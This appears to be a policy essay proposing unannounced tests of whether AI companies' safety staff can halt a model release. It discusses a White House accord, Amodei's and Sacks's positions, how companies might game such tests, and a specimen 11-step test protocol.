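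The social ties and the small staff would matter less in a test of the power to halt than in a judgement about whether a model is safe. Six people can run two tests a year, and somebody else can check the main results, which are times and signatures. The revocable authority is a more serious problem, because an examiner whom management can remove cannot enforce a penalty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the EU's code, describes an advisory role for outsiders, in which independent assessment "may inform decisions". METR stresses that the template does not represent its recommendations.

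Regulators can impose penalties that a company cannot cancel, and they don't depend on the company for contracts. American nuclear inspectors already watch exercises and can order a plant to repeat one. But an AI regulator would need people who understand how a release works, and the companies can pay those people far more. Supervision also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. Credit Suisse, for example, was a supervised bank when it lost $5.5 billion on Archegos.

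### What the White House deadlines will check

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

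The accord set no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish.

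None of these commitments tests whether safety staff can halt a deployment. On 1 February, an outsider could confirm that all six companies had a team, an auditor, a set of standards and a committee that had met, and still not know whether any of those people could stop a release the chief executive wanted. The companies also agreed to fix the problems their auditors identify, but a company can launch before finishing the fixes. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

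The commitments could still make a real test easier to arrange. The outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee could instruct the auditor to include safety staff's power to stop a release, the control that matters most in a dispute. One sentence in the auditor's contract would be enough: "Once a year, without warning management, test whether a safety objection stops a major release." The companies are signing these contracts in December, so the boards can easily add the sentence now.

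### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He would require an assessment whenever a company starts developing a new model or using one internally, according to Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026). The external auditor would be a federal agency or a government-licensed organisation.

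The government could also block both releases and training runs. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants a defined administrative process for this, so that decisions are not arbitrary or secret. Parekh calls the combined effect close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no danger was imminent.

A government power to block releases would give the public a second way to stop a dangerous model if the company's own safety staff failed to. But it wouldn't test whether those staff can halt a deployment, and the agency that held it would still rely on people inside the company to notice and report problems between inspections. If those people have learned that their objections are ignored, the agency may hear about a danger too late.

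Two of Amodei's ideas come closer to a test. Deutscher reports that he wants auditors to simulate cyberattacks to find out how well companies protect their model weights. A law could test the power to halt a deployment in the same way, by requiring staged safety findings. Amodei's embedded evaluators would work on site, like some bank supervisors, and check that safety practices work as the company describes them. They could watch a real dispute, but he does not appear to propose that they provoke one.

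The speed limit would also give evaluators something to observe. According to Parekh, Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. An evaluator could check whether the company waits the full 14 days when a rival has just released a better model, which would be good evidence about whether a deployment can be delayed.

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had rejected much of this approach before the essay appeared. He wants product liability, the threat of paying for harm, to discipline AI companies instead of an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). In October he objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier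 models. He warned that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*).

Sacks has a good point about scope. A start-up with one product can't easily absorb a week's delay, so a mandatory test should apply only to the largest developers, perhaps with a revenue threshold like the one in SB 53. His argument for liability is a weaker objection to testing. Liability gives a company a reason to want a working veto, but outsiders learn whether it has one only after someone has been harmed. Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns. The two can work together, since a court deciding whether a company was careless could ask to see its test results.

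### Gaming, secrecy, false alarms and delay

A company can game a test if it learns about it in advance. If each person who knows about the test has an independent 5% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak is 14% when three people know and 64% when twenty do. The examiner should tell as few people as possible and check messages afterwards for signs that someone warned the company. If someone did, the examiner should declare the test void, disclose this publicly and run another.

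Staged compliance is hard to detect. A chief executive might accept every halt that could plausibly be a test and override objections that are too detailed or too messy for an examiner to have invented. The best protection is to give the examiner access to decision logs, so that they can compare how the company handles planted and real objections. If planted findings stop releases within a day, while real ones of similar severity lead to a week of meetings and then a launch, the passed tests are very weak evidence that safety staff can halt a real deployment.

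A report on a halt test needs to reveal few secrets. The finding is invented, so describing it gives attackers nothing they can use, and the important results are how long each step took, who decided and whether the halt held. Companies will say that they can't publish results without revealing secrets, which is often true of a report on a model's weaknesses. For a halt test, the company could redact technical details and unannounced product names, provided that the examiner publishes the important results in full and reports the number of redactions.

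False alarms could make staff slower to believe real warnings, which is a reason to run one or two tests a year and not dozens. A company with a real veto can also fail a test, which would mislead observers. If it fails 10% of hard tests, it has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five. A second test makes a misleading failure less damaging. Such a company would fail twice in a row only 1% of the time, while a company without a real veto that fails 80% of hard tests would do so 64% of the time. If the company publishes both results, observers can still take the first into account. On these figures, a failure followed by a pass should lower an observer's confidence that the veto is real from 50% to 36%, unless the company changed its procedures between the tests.

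At $40 million a week, two seven-day delays a year would cost a company $80 million and give a rival that ran no tests a two-week gain. But Anthropic has already accepted a delay of at least six weeks, and OpenAI has taken a similar step, according to Deutscher, so both could probably accept a few days' delay for a test. The six companies that signed the accord have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could adopt the same test together and none would fall behind the others.

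### A specimen test protocol

The figures below are illustrative. "Safety decision-maker" means whoever is supposed to hold the veto, such as the SSC at OpenAI or the Responsible Scaling Officer at Anthropic.

1. The board appoints an outside examiner for three years. The examiner and its staff own no shares in the company and sell it no other services. Management cannot dismiss the examiner or reduce its fee.
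2. The board publishes this protocol before each year begins. Nobody may change it during the year.
3. The examiner runs two tests a year on major releases, including internal deployments, and chooses the dates by lot. Each test begins only after the chief executive has signed the launch plan. Releases that fix security flaws are exempt.
4. The examiner writes a false safety finding and shows it to five outside experts. The examiner uses it only if at least four of them would hold the release.
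5. The examiner publishes a hash of the scenario and leaves a sealed copy with a law firm.
6. At most three people at the company know about the test. None of them takes part in the release decision.
7. The company passes if the safety decision-maker's order stops the release within 24 hours of the finding becoming visible, and if the halt then holds. A limited release to selected customers counts as a failure.
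8. The halt holds if it lasts until the examiner ends the test, two to seven days after the order. The examiner chooses the length by lot, and ends the test early if a real emergency occurs or if someone is about to report the finding outside the company.
9. The examiner reads the original messages and decision logs and interviews staff in private. The company disciplines nobody for their part in the test.
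10. Within 60 days, the examiner publishes the result, the time each step took, who ordered the halt, whether the chief executive opposed it and what the delay cost. The company may redact technical details but none of these items.
11. If the company fails, cancels a test or refuses access, its next major release waits until it passes another test. Management cannot waive this rule. The board can do so only by publishing its reasons 30 days before the release.
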